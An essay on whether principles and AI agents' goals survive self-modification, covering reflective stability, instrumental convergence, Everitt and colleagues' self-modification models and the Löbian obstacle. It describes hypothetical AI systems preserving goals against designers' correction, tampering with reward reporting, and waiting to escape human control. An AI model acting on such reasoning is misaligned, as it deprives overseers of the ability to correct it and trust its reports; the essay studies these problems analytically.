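# Can a normative principle justify its own preservation under self-modification?

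## What does it mean for a principle to choose itself?

A normative principle is an agent's rule about what to do, choose, value or believe. An agent here is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a committee or a computer program. Some agents can change their principles, and they have to judge any change by the principles they hold now. In the usual illustration, someone offers Gandhi a pill that he knows will make him want to kill people. He predicts that if he takes it, he will act on that desire and more people will die. He regards this as bad, so he refuses.

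The argument, which the LessWrong article *preference stability* sets out in roughly this form, depends on which values Gandhi uses to judge the pill. After taking it, he might be perfectly content, with murderous desires and the means to satisfy them. If he judged the pill by the values he would have then, he might well accept it. But he makes the decision before taking the pill, using his current values, and by those he sees no good in being a satisfied murderer.

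Taking the pill would be an act of self-modification, in which an agent changes its own goals, rules or reasoning, or replaces itself with a successor. A successor is whichever agent acts afterwards, whether the same man with altered desires or a machine that another machine built. Both cases raise the same problem for the deciding agent, because another agent's dispositions, or its own altered ones, will determine what happens next.

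Self-application means using a principle to decide whether to keep that same principle. If the principle ranks outcomes, the agent lists its options (keep the principle, amend it, or drop it), predicts how its successor would behave under each, ranks the predicted results by its current principle, and picks the best. Other principles are harder to apply this way. A rule against lying does not clearly forbid taking a pill that will turn one into a liar, because taking a pill is not a lie. Such a rule may have no bearing on whether the agent should keep it unless someone adds a further rule about keeping it.

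### Endorsing, undermining, effacing

From here on, a principle "recommends" an act if someone who applied it correctly to the facts would conclude in favour of the act. A principle is self-endorsing if it recommends its own retention when applied to itself, and self-undermining if it recommends its own rejection in at least some circumstances. For example, a committee that decides by simple majority may use that rule to replace it with a two-thirds requirement.

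The philosopher Derek Parfit used the term "self-effacing" for a narrower case, in which a theory's followers should, by its own standards, stop believing it because its aims would then be better achieved. His example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is the Self-interest Theory, which gives each person one ultimate aim, that his own life go as well as possible for him. Parfit imagines that lie detectors have made everyone transparent. Many beneficial agreements require each party to keep a promise even when doing so is worse for him, and people will make them only with those they can see are trustworthy. Suppose also that nobody can become trustworthy in this way while believing that it is irrational to do what is worse for oneself. By the standards of the Self-interest Theory, each person should then come to believe that keeping such promises is rational. If similar arguments applied to everyone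 and to the theory as a whole, and everyone could change his beliefs, all its followers would abandon it because its own standards required them to.

Parfit distinguished a self-effacing theory, which tells people to stop believing it, from a theory that fails in its own terms. People who follow a self-effacing theory's advice do better by its own measure, so its aim is met even when no one believes it any more. The committee's majority rule differs from both because it has no aim that the change could serve, so it can undermine itself without being self-effacing.

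### Consistency and stability

Writers on self-modifying AI use two further terms to describe properties of agents, such as having a certain goal or following a certain decision procedure. A property is reflectively consistent if agents that have it approve at least some successors that also have it. It is reflectively stable if they approve only successors that also have it.

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any plan good enough to pass a threshold. Suppose its threshold is an expected nine paperclips, meaning a probability-weighted average of nine across possible outcomes. It will approve a successor satisficer with the same threshold if it expects that successor to deliver at least nine, so satisficing is reflectively consistent. But satisficing is not reflectively stable, because the agent may also approve a maximiser, which always takes the plan with the highest expected number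 of paperclips and so also meets the threshold.

The essay *Satisficers want to become maximisers* pressed the point further with an inequality. Write U for the quantity the agent cares about and E for its expected value. Then

E(U, given an agent that maximises U) ≥ E(U, given an agent that satisfices U),

because wherever the two agents would choose differently, the satisficer's choice has the lower expected value. The essay allowed one exception, a world where others penalise an agent specifically for being a maximiser. Taken alone, the inequality shows only that a maximiser is an acceptable replacement. A satisficer that already expects to reach its threshold has no reason to move.

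A reader of the essay gave a case in which a satisficer does have a reason to rewrite itself. Sally, a satisficer whose threshold is an expected total of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected total is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximiser would hold out for the 10 and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so Sally can meet her threshold by rewriting herself as a maximiser. Satisficing therefore undermines itself in this game, although in many ordinary situations it permits a satisficer either to remain one or to change.

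Two replies limit what the example can prove. The first is that Sally needs the rewrite only because she chooses one move at a time. If she could settle on a whole plan before the toss and stick to it, she would plan to refuse the 9. Other readers objected to the definition. If a "satisficer" is an agent for which paperclips beyond the ninth have no value, then 9 and 10 are equally good, both versions of Sally score 8.5, and she gains nothing by changing. The essay's author answered that such an agent already maximises a quantity with a ceiling, and that the remaining disagreement was about words. That seems right, but it also means that nobody can say whether "satisficing" survives self-application without specifying the exact rule.

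The other imaginary agent is the paperclip maximiser. It judges a successor by how many paperclips the successor will make, and an agent that wanted something else would ordinarily make fewer. It therefore approves only successors that also maximise paperclips, so its goal is reflectively stable. An exception would be a world in which some powerful being punishes every agent that leaves its own code alone. Arbital's *Reflective stability*, an entry on a website devoted largely to AI alignment, defines the term as stability "in some regard". Here only the goal is stable, and the maximiser may replace its memory, planning methods and hardware if the new ones yield more paperclips. Some properties lack even reflective consistency. The standard example is causal decision theory, the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. It is said to recommend building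 successors that follow a different rule.

This matters in practice to people who build such agents. *Why Reflective Stability is Important* describes a hypothetical program containing a search that runs for exactly 100 rounds. Its designer has proved that a search of that length cannot find a malicious program capable of taking over the system. But if more rounds give better results, the system has a reason to raise the number, and once it does, the proof no longer applies.

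### Four questions

Discussions of self-modification often slide between four questions that need separate answers.

Whether a principle recommends its own retention depends on the principle's content and the facts, not on what the agent concludes, since agents make mistakes. One commenter on the essay about the 100-round search noted that an agent with a bad decision theory may wrongly conclude that its theory is the best and keep it for that reason.

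An agent may be unable to establish that its successor will keep the principle. Gandhi's case is unusually easy because he knows what the pill will do. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) used the same pill to argue that most goals should survive reflection, provided that the AI can correctly predict the results of its own changes. They added that such a system might need to make a million changes to its code, one after another, without a catastrophic error. If each change carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of losing the goal, the goal would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all.

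An agent can rarely test a successor by working out everything it will do. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for help with research on this problem, explains that the hard case is trusting another agent without being able to reason about its future actions in detail, as with a successor cleverer than its maker. Researchers say a property "tiles" when it persists through a chain of successors in which each agent approves the next. The article *tiling agents* explains that in a system of formal logic, trust would come from a proof that whatever the successor concludes is true, but Löb's theorem stands in the way of such proofs. The difficulty recurs with each successor. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that when a system revises the mechanism that selects its successors, people must recheck any guarantee they established for the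 old mechanism. It lists as an open question how such guarantees could last through long series of updates in systems built on language models.

The agent may be unable or unwilling to act on the recommendation. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) considers a machine whose ranking of the same outcomes shifts over time, so that its later self will undo what its present self wants done. Such a machine has reason to change its preferences, but the paper gives six reasons why it might not, at least at first. For instance, its creators may have restricted its ability to alter its goals, or it may prefer to wait until it is free of human control. Parfit's promise-keepers have a similar problem. People cannot adopt a belief merely because having it would benefit them, so he supposed that they would need hypnotists, who would also have to make them forget being hypnotized.

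An agent's statements about its own modification are a poor guide to what it would do, as recent experiments on language models illustrate. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports that training models on different descriptions of themselves changed the preferences they stated about modification and about their successors. The choices were hypothetical and single-turn, and no model had access to tools or to its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), a study of 54 self-improvement experiments on six models, honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared among the stated values in most runs of every model and stayed there through repeated revision. One model, GPT-4o, kept these words through more than 100 revisions, but a judge who did not know which version was which could not tell its changes from what they had replaced.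 The study did not measure whether the models' behaviour persisted along with their stated values.

A principle that recommends its own preservation is not thereby shown to be correct. Gandhi wants to remain someone who does not kill, and the paperclip maximiser wants to remain a paperclip maximiser, for parallel reasons. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, named the general pattern: an agent could have either of two properties, and would choose to keep whichever one it had. He contrasted such properties with ordinary defects. A self-improving machine that misunderstands general relativity will probably correct the mistake as it gets better at understanding the world, but a machine that wants paperclips instead of human flourishing has nothing to correct by its own standards. Accidents can also become permanent in this way. *An overall schema for the friendly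 AI problems* describes someone who tries to reconcile the preservation of cultures with individual freedom and at some point discards one of the two. This makes the task much easier, and the lost value is unlikely to return. These examples leave open whether self-endorsement is still some evidence for a principle, even if far from conclusive.

The four questions can have different answers in a single case. Suppose the owners of a paperclip maximiser have locked its code and will install a new planning program tonight, which the machine cannot inspect. Judged by its goal, the machine should keep that goal. But it cannot establish that the agent running tomorrow will have the same goal, and it cannot refuse the installation. Few people would say that its attachment to paperclips shows that paperclips are worth maximising. Gandhi, by contrast, knows what his pill does and can refuse it, and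 most people think he is right about murder. This may be why the four questions look like one question in his case.

### Where the vocabulary came from

The terms have two main sources that developed largely apart. "Self-effacing" comes from Parfit's moral philosophy, where the agents are people and what changes is their beliefs or motives. "Reflectively consistent", "reflectively stable" and "tiling" come from work on self-modifying AI, much of it by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The 2010 paper with the Gandhi pill uses the phrase "stable under reflection" for goals. John Rawls's similar-sounding "reflective equilibrium", which the paper also mentions, is the state a person reaches by adjusting principles and particular judgements to fit one another. A reflectively stable agent, by contrast, need never adjust its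 goal.

The argument that an AI system would preserve its own goals is older than most of the terms now used to discuss it. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) traces it to at least Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007 and Stephen Omohundro in 2008, but Yudkowsky (2002) had made the central point in a message to an online discussion. He wrote that a simple goal system would evaluate any change to its goals by its current goals, and would keep them even where people would find them "boring and stupid and wrong". In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) predicted that almost all advanced systems would protect their utility functions, the scales on which they score outcomes, and discussed some exceptional systems that would try to change theirs.

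## Does an agent that has a goal have reason to keep it?

Omohundro predicted that advanced systems would protect their utility functions. He argued that an agent's future actions depend on the goals it has then. If it still has its present goal, it will work towards that goal, which makes success more likely. Keeping the goal is therefore a means of achieving it, and an agent that chooses effective means has a reason to keep it. The argument does not depend on what the goal is, so it should hold for almost any goal, from curing a disease to making paperclips.

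A designer does not have to program this behaviour. Omohundro reasoned from microeconomic theory, as *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains, and the tendencies he described follow from assuming that a system pursues some goal rationally. He called them "drives", but *Instrumental succession* points out that he did not mean anything conscious or psychological. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later restated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones.

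In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to examine the thesis, supposing that an agent's desires are selected at random. Even then, instrumental rationality biases the agent towards choices that preserve its desires. This only partly supports Omohundro's conclusion, because a bias can be slight and Omohundro expected almost every advanced system to behave this way.

### Three ways of valuing the future

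Omohundro's argument assumes that an agent judges the future by its current goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues made this assumption explicit in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and worked out what happens without it.

In their model an agent acts in rounds. Each round it chooses an action in the world and the policy it will use in the next round, and the environment then responds with an observation. A policy is a complete rule for picking an action, given everything that has happened so far. In a second version, the agent chooses its next utility function, and its later self follows whatever policy is best by that function. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification here, because a single policy can already specify how to respond to each new experience.

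A utility function u gives each round a score between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the scores but gives later rounds less weight, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

value = u(round 1) + γ × u(round 2) + γ² × u(round 3) + …

A score of 1 in every round is therefore worth 1/(1 − γ) in total.

Everitt and colleagues compared three agents that calculate this value differently. A hedonistic agent scores each round with the utility function it will have after that round's rewrite, so it values its later selves scoring highly by whatever utility functions they have. An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts that its present policy will keep choosing its actions, even if it has just installed another. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts that the policy it installs will choose its later actions.

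Their example is a program that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and is rewarded for legal moves and for winning. A bug in the interface lets the program type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always gives a score of 1.

Some invented numbers show how the three agents would treat this command. Let γ be 0.9, so that a constant score of 1 per round is worth 10. If the program keeps its utility function, it plays well and earns an average of 0.6 per round, which is worth 6. Suppose instead that it enters the command and still makes its usual good move in that round, earning 0.6. Its later self will be equally content with every move. Suppose that this later self plays carelessly and earns only 0.1 per round by the original scoring.

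The hedonistic agent uses the new function to score the future after the rewrite, which gives 1 in every round and 10 in total. The ignorant agent expects to go on playing well, so it calculates 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6. The realistic agent foresees that it will play carelessly. Careless play forever is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 under the original function, so this agent calculates 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5.

| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy it expects to act | Value of keeping | Value of rewriting | Choice |
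|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | future | present | 6 | 10 | rewrites |
| Ignorant | present | present | 6 | 6 | either |
| Realistic | present | future | 6 | 1.5 | keeps |

The hedonistic result does not depend on these numbers, because no policy can score more than 1 per round. A hedonistic agent can therefore never do better than to install a function that always gives 1. Everitt and colleagues thought that such an agent might then care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop. It might instead not care whether anyone shut it down. The ignorant agent has no desire to change, but it sees no difference between the options, so it may damage itself by accident.

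### What the theorem guarantees

Everitt and colleagues proved that, for realistic agents, self-modification does no harm by the standards of the original utility function. If the agent's first policy is optimal, then in every later round its current policy will choose an action at least as good, by that function, as the one the first policy would have chosen.

The proof goes round by round. The first policy is optimal by assumption. Suppose the agent's policy is still optimal in some later round but is about to install a successor that would act worse after some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so the successor is worth less than the original policy. An optimal policy would not choose the less valuable option, so the successor must be optimal too.

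Bill Hibbard showed in 2012 that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unmodified. This result is weaker than the 2016 theorem, which covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. Hibbard's result holds even for the ignorant agent, which can break its tie by doing nothing.

A realistic agent may still rewrite itself. It could adopt faster code that behaves essentially the same way, or even a different utility function if that function led to equally good actions. In an online discussion of a later paper, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a reader described an agent that wants to make paperclips without killing anyone. If killing could not yield any more paperclips in the time remaining, the agent would lose nothing by dropping the condition against killing. The theorem therefore gives the agent reason to preserve the results its original goal favours, and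 to keep the goal itself only as far as those results depend on it.

The guarantee also rests on several assumptions:

- The agent's scores and observations depend on what it does in the world and not on how it rewrites itself.
- The agent knows what each rewrite would do.
- The agent always picks the best option.
- Nobody else changes the agent.

The model lets the agent make any rewrite at any time, which is more than real systems can do. This strengthens the result, since an agent that would refuse every harmful rewrite is also safe when fewer are available. But the theorem covers only changes to the agent. The chess program might leave its utility function alone and tamper with the software that reports the results, so that every game is reported as a win.

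Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original utility function, since that is what they maximise. Their more informative finding is that an agent, such as the chess program, keeps its goal only if it has foresight and judges outcomes by its present standards.

Preserving the goal may also be bad for the people who built the agent. If they specified the wrong utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they gave it a provisional function to revise as it learned what they wanted, it has a reason to stop learning, because a later self with a revised function would make choices that score worse by the present one. It may also stop trying unfamiliar actions, because experiments usually lower its expected score, and then it may never discover that its beliefs about the world are wrong.

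An edit can damage an agent's ability to learn even when its goal stays fixed. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (October 2025) showed that edits which raise an agent's utility can destroy this ability. For example, a forecasting program might test itself on past prices and enlarge its model whenever a larger one fits them better. Once the model is flexible enough to fit any set of prices, a good fit to past prices is no evidence that it will predict tomorrow's. The program still has the goal of predicting prices, but it has become worse at pursuing it. A realistic agent would refuse such an edit if it knew the full consequences, but a program that has to estimate the benefit from its existing data may accept it.

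### Agents that make small mistakes

No real agent always finds the best option. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) showed that even a nearly perfect agent can lose more than a little by being able to rewrite itself.

They considered an agent whose choices at the start are worth at most a small amount ε less than the best possible. They then asked how much value the agent could be losing from round t onwards, counting from that round and without discounting for the rounds before it. On average over what the agent might observe, the loss can be as large as

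min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) ).

If the agent loses δ from round t onwards, that loss discounted to round 1 is γ^(t−1) × δ. The discounted loss cannot exceed ε, so δ cannot exceed ε/γ^(t−1). The second term in the formula is the most that any agent could lose.

With γ at 0.9 again and ε at 0.01, the bound starts at 0.01 out of a possible 10. It reaches about 0.1 in round 23 and about 1 in round 45, and by round 67 it allows the agent to lose everything. The bound grows faster with heavier discounting, doubling every round at γ = 0.5.

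An agent in round 1 counts a loss of 1 in round 45 as a loss of about 0.01. A perfect optimiser would still avoid it, but an agent that makes errors of about 0.01 may install a successor that leads to it. Tětek and colleagues also proved that some agents do almost as badly as the bound allows. And the bound limits only the average loss. A rewrite that would ruin the agent only after a very rare observation has almost no expected loss, so even a tiny ε can permit it.

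Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or a discount factor that gives too little weight to the future. All three errors reduce the utility an agent achieves. With γ at 0.9, an agent can lose at most 0.2 out of 10 if its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per round, and at most about 1.65 if its beliefs are wrong by up to 0.01. But these limits do not grow with time, and they are the same for agents that cannot modify themselves. A self-modifying agent with one of these errors approves only successors that do well by its slightly mistaken standards, so it passes the mistake on without making it worse.

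The result for imperfect choosers describes the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent would decline. By the agent's own discounted standard in round 1, the whole decline is a loss of at most ε, so the agent's goal gives it only a weak reason to prevent the decline. But the decline is a serious problem for designers who care about round 67 as much as round 1 and introduced discounting only to make the calculations manageable. Telling the agent about its carelessness might not help, since it could be just as careless in using that information.

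### Goals that other agents can see

The harmlessness theorem assumes that the environment does not react when the agent rewrites itself. But Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) described agents that gain by changing their utility functions because others respond to the change.

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes an extreme case in which a more powerful AI, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, kidnaps the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the same goal. Suppose the captor will make a million paperclips if the maximiser obeys and destroy all existing paperclips if it refuses. If the maximiser judges by the number of paperclips, it should obey and stop caring about them.

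This depends on whether the captor can inspect the maximiser's goals, since otherwise the maximiser would do better to pretend to have changed. It also depends on whether the captor keeps its promise, because once the maximiser has changed, it will no longer care whether anyone makes the paperclips. Similarly, Parfit's promise-keepers gained by giving up the Self-interest Theory only because other people could see what they believed.

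Omohundro's reasoning still applies in these cases, but it leads to a different answer. The maximiser compares goals by how many paperclips each will produce, and here the goal it does not have will produce more. Wanting paperclips usually gives the maximiser reason to keep wanting them, but it has reason to stop if another agent offers enough in return.

### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

Everyone discussed so far agrees that an agent that gave up its goal would ordinarily be making a mistake by the standards of its present goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny this. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Omohundro's argument can appeal only to means-rationality, because it is meant to apply to agents with any goal,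 even a pointless one.

They argue that means-rationality forbids an agent only from failing to take a required means to a goal it has. An agent that abandons its goal never does this. It has not failed before it abandons the goal, and although it does nothing to achieve the goal afterwards, it no longer has that goal.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* claims only that an agent that changes its goals is not being irrational about means by doing so. It does not predict that agents will change their goals. In the online discussion of the paper, Southan agreed that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and is usually rational.

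One critic responded with a simplified version of an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows that unless she presses a certain button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish the wall. She does not press it. According to Southan and colleagues, Marian is never irrational. The critic answered that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and is rejecting something she needs to get one. This answer judges a single decision by what she wants when she makes it, so it does not require her to be consistent over time.

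The paper anticipates this reply and calls it the delay objection. It accepts that Marian would normally be irrational to ensure today that she will lack what she needs tomorrow, but it makes an exception when what she will lack is the goal itself. It argues that someone who has dropped a goal no longer holds it when the failure comes, so she does not fail at any goal she then has. The critic replied that being irrational about means consists in not taking the necessary means, no matter when the resulting failure occurs.

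The reason they give for the exception would also excuse too much. Suppose a dying woman wants her children to inherit her house and knows that it will go to someone else unless she signs a will. If she doesn't sign, the failure will happen after her death, when she no longer has any goals, so she will never have failed to achieve a goal that she had at the time. Yet she plainly neglects the means to something she wants, because she wants her children to have the house whether or not she is still there to want it. Southan and colleagues could limit their exception to cases in which the missing means is the goal itself, but they would then need another reason to treat a goal differently from other means, such as a signature.

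Suppose Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a piece of cake. Another reader counted one failure if she abandons the goal and none if she keeps it. Southan counted none even if she abandons it, because by Tuesday it is no longer her goal. But if Ronya expects to be too ill to eat on one occasion in ten, then by Southan's count keeping the goal would lead to some failures and abandoning it would lead to none. If she wanted to minimise such failures, she ought to abandon any goal she did not expect to achieve perfectly. Southan did not say that agents should minimise them, and denied that abandoning a goal has to satisfy anything. But then it is hard to see how Ronya's goal could guide her at all on Monday night.

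Much of the dispute is about what it means to have a goal. One reader argued that a goal has to work like a desire, causing an agent to choose whatever it expects to bring the goal about. An agent with such a goal will resist losing it, because it expects that the loss would keep the goal from being achieved. Southan acknowledged that this was the right place to look for a challenge, but defined a terminal goal more broadly, as anything an agent pursues for its own sake. A machine might have a goal in this sense without caring about it the way Gandhi cares about not killing.

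A reader expressed the difference in symbols. Let V₀ be the agent's present values, and let Vₜ and sₜ be its values and the state of the world at a later time t. An agent that maximises the expected sum of V₀(sₜ) over time has a reason to keep its present values. An agent that maximises the expected sum of Vₜ(sₜ) would prefer to give itself values that are very easy to satisfy. Everitt and colleagues call the first agent realistic and the second hedonistic, and both can be good at choosing means. Southan denied that the paper's argument was about hedonistic agents. Still, the comparison supports part of the objection, because skill at choosing means does not determine which values an agent should use to judge the future.

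The same reader thought that people would probably build AI systems that judge the future by their present values. Humans roughly do this, current AI systems seem to do it to some extent, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Southan found this plausible but pointed out that it covers fewer agents than Omohundro and Bostrom might have liked, because the instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to apply to any likely superintelligence, including one that is nothing like the minds we know.

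## Why can a reasoner not prove that its own reasoning is sound?

Everitt and colleagues showed that a foresighted agent does not harm itself by rewriting itself, but they assumed that the agent knows what each rewrite would do. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) considers an agent that lacks this knowledge and must judge a successor by how it reasons. In the simplest version of the design, the agent cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

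### An agent that acts only on proofs

The agent has a goal and a formal system, which is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a computer to check any proof. Its one rule is to perform an act only after proving, in that system, that the act will achieve the goal. For example, a program that controls the gates of a reservoir might have the goal that the reservoir does not overflow tonight. It will open a gate only after proving that, if it opens the gate, the reservoir will not overflow tonight.

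The program could also build a new program and give it control of the gates. Suppose the new program has the same goal and follows the same rule, but finds proofs faster. The builder may hand over control only if it can prove that the reservoir will not overflow with the new program in charge.

The builder cannot work out exactly how the successor will set the gates, because the settings will depend on tonight's rain and on proofs that the builder is too slow to find. Similarly, anyone who could predict every move of a strong chess program could play as well as the program does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require the builder to approve its successor without knowing the successor's particular acts. They call this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who argued that authors cannot depict in detail characters far more intelligent than themselves.

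The builder does know the successor's rule. Let b stand for the statement that the successor sets the gates in some particular way, let G stand for the statement that the reservoir does not overflow, and read the arrow → as "if … then". The builder might reason like this:

1. The successor will do b only if its formal system proves b → G.
2. If the successor's system proves b → G, then b → G is true.
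3. So if the successor does b, G is true.

The builder can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code, and step 3 follows from the other two. (The builder must also show that the successor will settle on some setting, but suppose that it can.)

The difficulty is step 2. The builder does not know which setting the successor will choose, so it needs step 2 for every setting the successor might choose. If it knew the setting, it could itself look for the proof. When both programs use the same system, the builder accepts every step of such a proof, so it would reach b → G without step 2. The general form of step 2 is the soundness schema: for every sentence φ, if the system proves φ, then φ is true.

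### How a system can describe its own proofs

To reason about the successor's proofs, the builder needs a way to express "the system proves φ". Kurt Gödel showed how to do this in arithmetic by assigning a code number to every sentence and every finite list of sentences. A computer can check whether a list is a correct proof, so "the number p codes a proof of φ" becomes a statement about numbers that a calculation can settle. "Some number codes a proof of φ" is then also a statement about numbers. Logicians abbreviate it to □φ, read as "φ is provable".

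The standard example of a system that can express this is Peano Arithmetic (PA), whose axioms cover addition, multiplication and mathematical induction on the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. For any such system T, it is easy to confuse "T proves φ", a remark about T from the outside, with □φ, a sentence in T's own language that T may or may not prove. Three facts connect them, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* credits to the logician Martin Löb:

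- **Checking:** if T proves φ, then T proves □φ, because it can verify the proof by calculation.
- **Joining:** T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), because a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ together make a proof of ψ.
- **Checking the check:** T proves □φ → □□φ. This is the checking fact again, but now as something T itself can prove.

The soundness schema, □φ → φ, is true for PA, since everything PA proves about the natural numbers is true. But PA cannot prove every instance of it.

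### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, and ¬ means "not". A system is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction, so ¬□⊥ expresses T's consistency in T's own language. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if T is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, T does not prove ¬□⊥. This already prevents T from proving the full soundness schema, because one instance is □⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to ¬□⊥ since ⊥ is false.

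Löb's theorem covers all the other instances. If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. So T can prove that φ is true if provable in T only when T already proves φ itself. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) draws the same conclusion about proof systems.

Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, answered Henkin's question of whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. Löb's theorem shows that it is. If H is equivalent to □H, then T proves □H → H, and so T proves H. The theorem therefore also has positive uses, and programs that can read one another's code can use it to secure cooperation.

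Löb also described a paradox in ordinary language that uses the same reasoning as the proof. Writers often illustrate it with the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose the sentence is true. Then what it states holds and its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This shows only that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is what the sentence states, so the sentence is true, and Santa Claus exists.

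The proof of Löb's theorem replaces "true" with "provable". Let S be "Santa Claus exists", though any sentence would do. Gödel's method for building self-referring sentences gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". If T proves □S → S, then T proves every line in the table.

| Line | T proves | Reason | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □S → S | assumption | If it is provable that Santa Claus exists, he exists. |
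| 2 | L ↔ (□L → S) | how L is built | L amounts to "if L is provable, Santa Claus exists". |
| 3 | □(L → (□L → S)) | line 2, checking | It is provable that L implies "if L is provable, Santa Claus exists". |
| 4 | □L → □(□L → S) | line 3, joining | A proof of L would yield a proof of "if L is provable, Santa Claus exists". |
| 5 | □L → (□□L → □S) | line 4, joining | If L is provable, then a proof that L is provable would yield a proof that Santa Claus exists. |
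| 6 | □L → □□L | checking the check | If L is provable, it is provable that L is provable. |
| 7 | □L → □S | lines 5 and 6 | A proof of L would yield a proof that Santa Claus exists. |
| 8 | □L → S | lines 7 and 1 | If L is provable, Santa Claus exists. |
| 9 | L | lines 8 and 2 | Line 8 is what L states, so L holds. |
| 10 | □L | line 9, checking | L is provable. |
| 11 | S | lines 8 and 10 | Santa Claus exists. |

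The argument uses the assumption in line 8. Without the assumption, it would stop at line 7, which is harmless because it shows only that a proof of L would lead to a proof of S. With ⊥ in place of S, the argument shows that if T proved its own consistency, it would prove a contradiction, which is Gödel's second theorem again.

□φ → φ can be true but unprovable in PA because PA's axioms do not describe the natural numbers completely. They also hold in some structures that contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. In such a structure, one of the extra numbers can fit the arithmetical description of a proof of φ, even though nobody could write that proof down, and φ can be false. PA proves only what holds in every structure that satisfies its axioms, so it cannot prove □φ → φ if this happens in any of them.

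### A chain of weaker and weaker successors

Suppose both reservoir programs use the system T. To approve the successor by the three-step argument, the builder must prove □(b → G) → (b → G) for every setting b the successor might choose. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for settings it can already prove safe.

Suppose T cannot prove that closing all the gates, one possible setting, is safe. Then the builder also cannot prove that closing them would be safe if the successor had a proof that it was. If T is sound, the successor will never close the gates without good reason, but the builder cannot rule out that it will act on a faulty proof. The builder can approve the successor in this way only if it can already prove that every available setting is safe, in which case the successor's reasoning hardly matters.

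Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a machine about to modify itself cannot even affirm that its current reasoning is sound. A builder would therefore face the same problem with an exact copy of itself as with a faster successor.

The builder can approve a successor whose system is weaker than its own. Suppose the builder's system contains the soundness schema for the successor's system. Whenever the successor's system proves φ, the builder's system can verify the proof and apply the schema to conclude φ, so it proves everything the successor's system proves. It also proves that the successor's system is consistent, which, by Gödel's theorem, the successor's system cannot prove. The builder's system is therefore strictly stronger.

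The successor faces the same restriction when it builds its own successor, so each agent in the line must use a weaker system than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) also describes it as a sequence of agents with successively weaker logical theories.

For any system T, let T+1 be T together with the soundness schema for T, let T+2 be T+1 together with the schema for T+1, and so on. An agent that uses PA+3 can approve a successor that uses PA+2, which can approve one that uses PA+1, which can approve one that uses PA. The PA agent can still act on its own proofs, but it cannot approve another PA agent this way.

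Designers who expected a million rewrites could start with PA+1,000,000, but they would have to choose the number in advance. They could put off the choice by starting with a system that contains the axioms of PA+n for every finite n. An agent with that system can approve a successor at any level, but that successor's level is finite, and the chain has only that many steps left. Infinite chains require less straightforward definitions of the agents' systems, some of which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff supplied.

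Moving to a stronger system in the hierarchy does not solve the problem either. To rewrite itself to use PA+1, an agent that reasons in PA would have to trust PA+1, but PA cannot prove even its own soundness. A program meant to improve itself could therefore approve changes that weaken its logic but could not justify changes that strengthen it.

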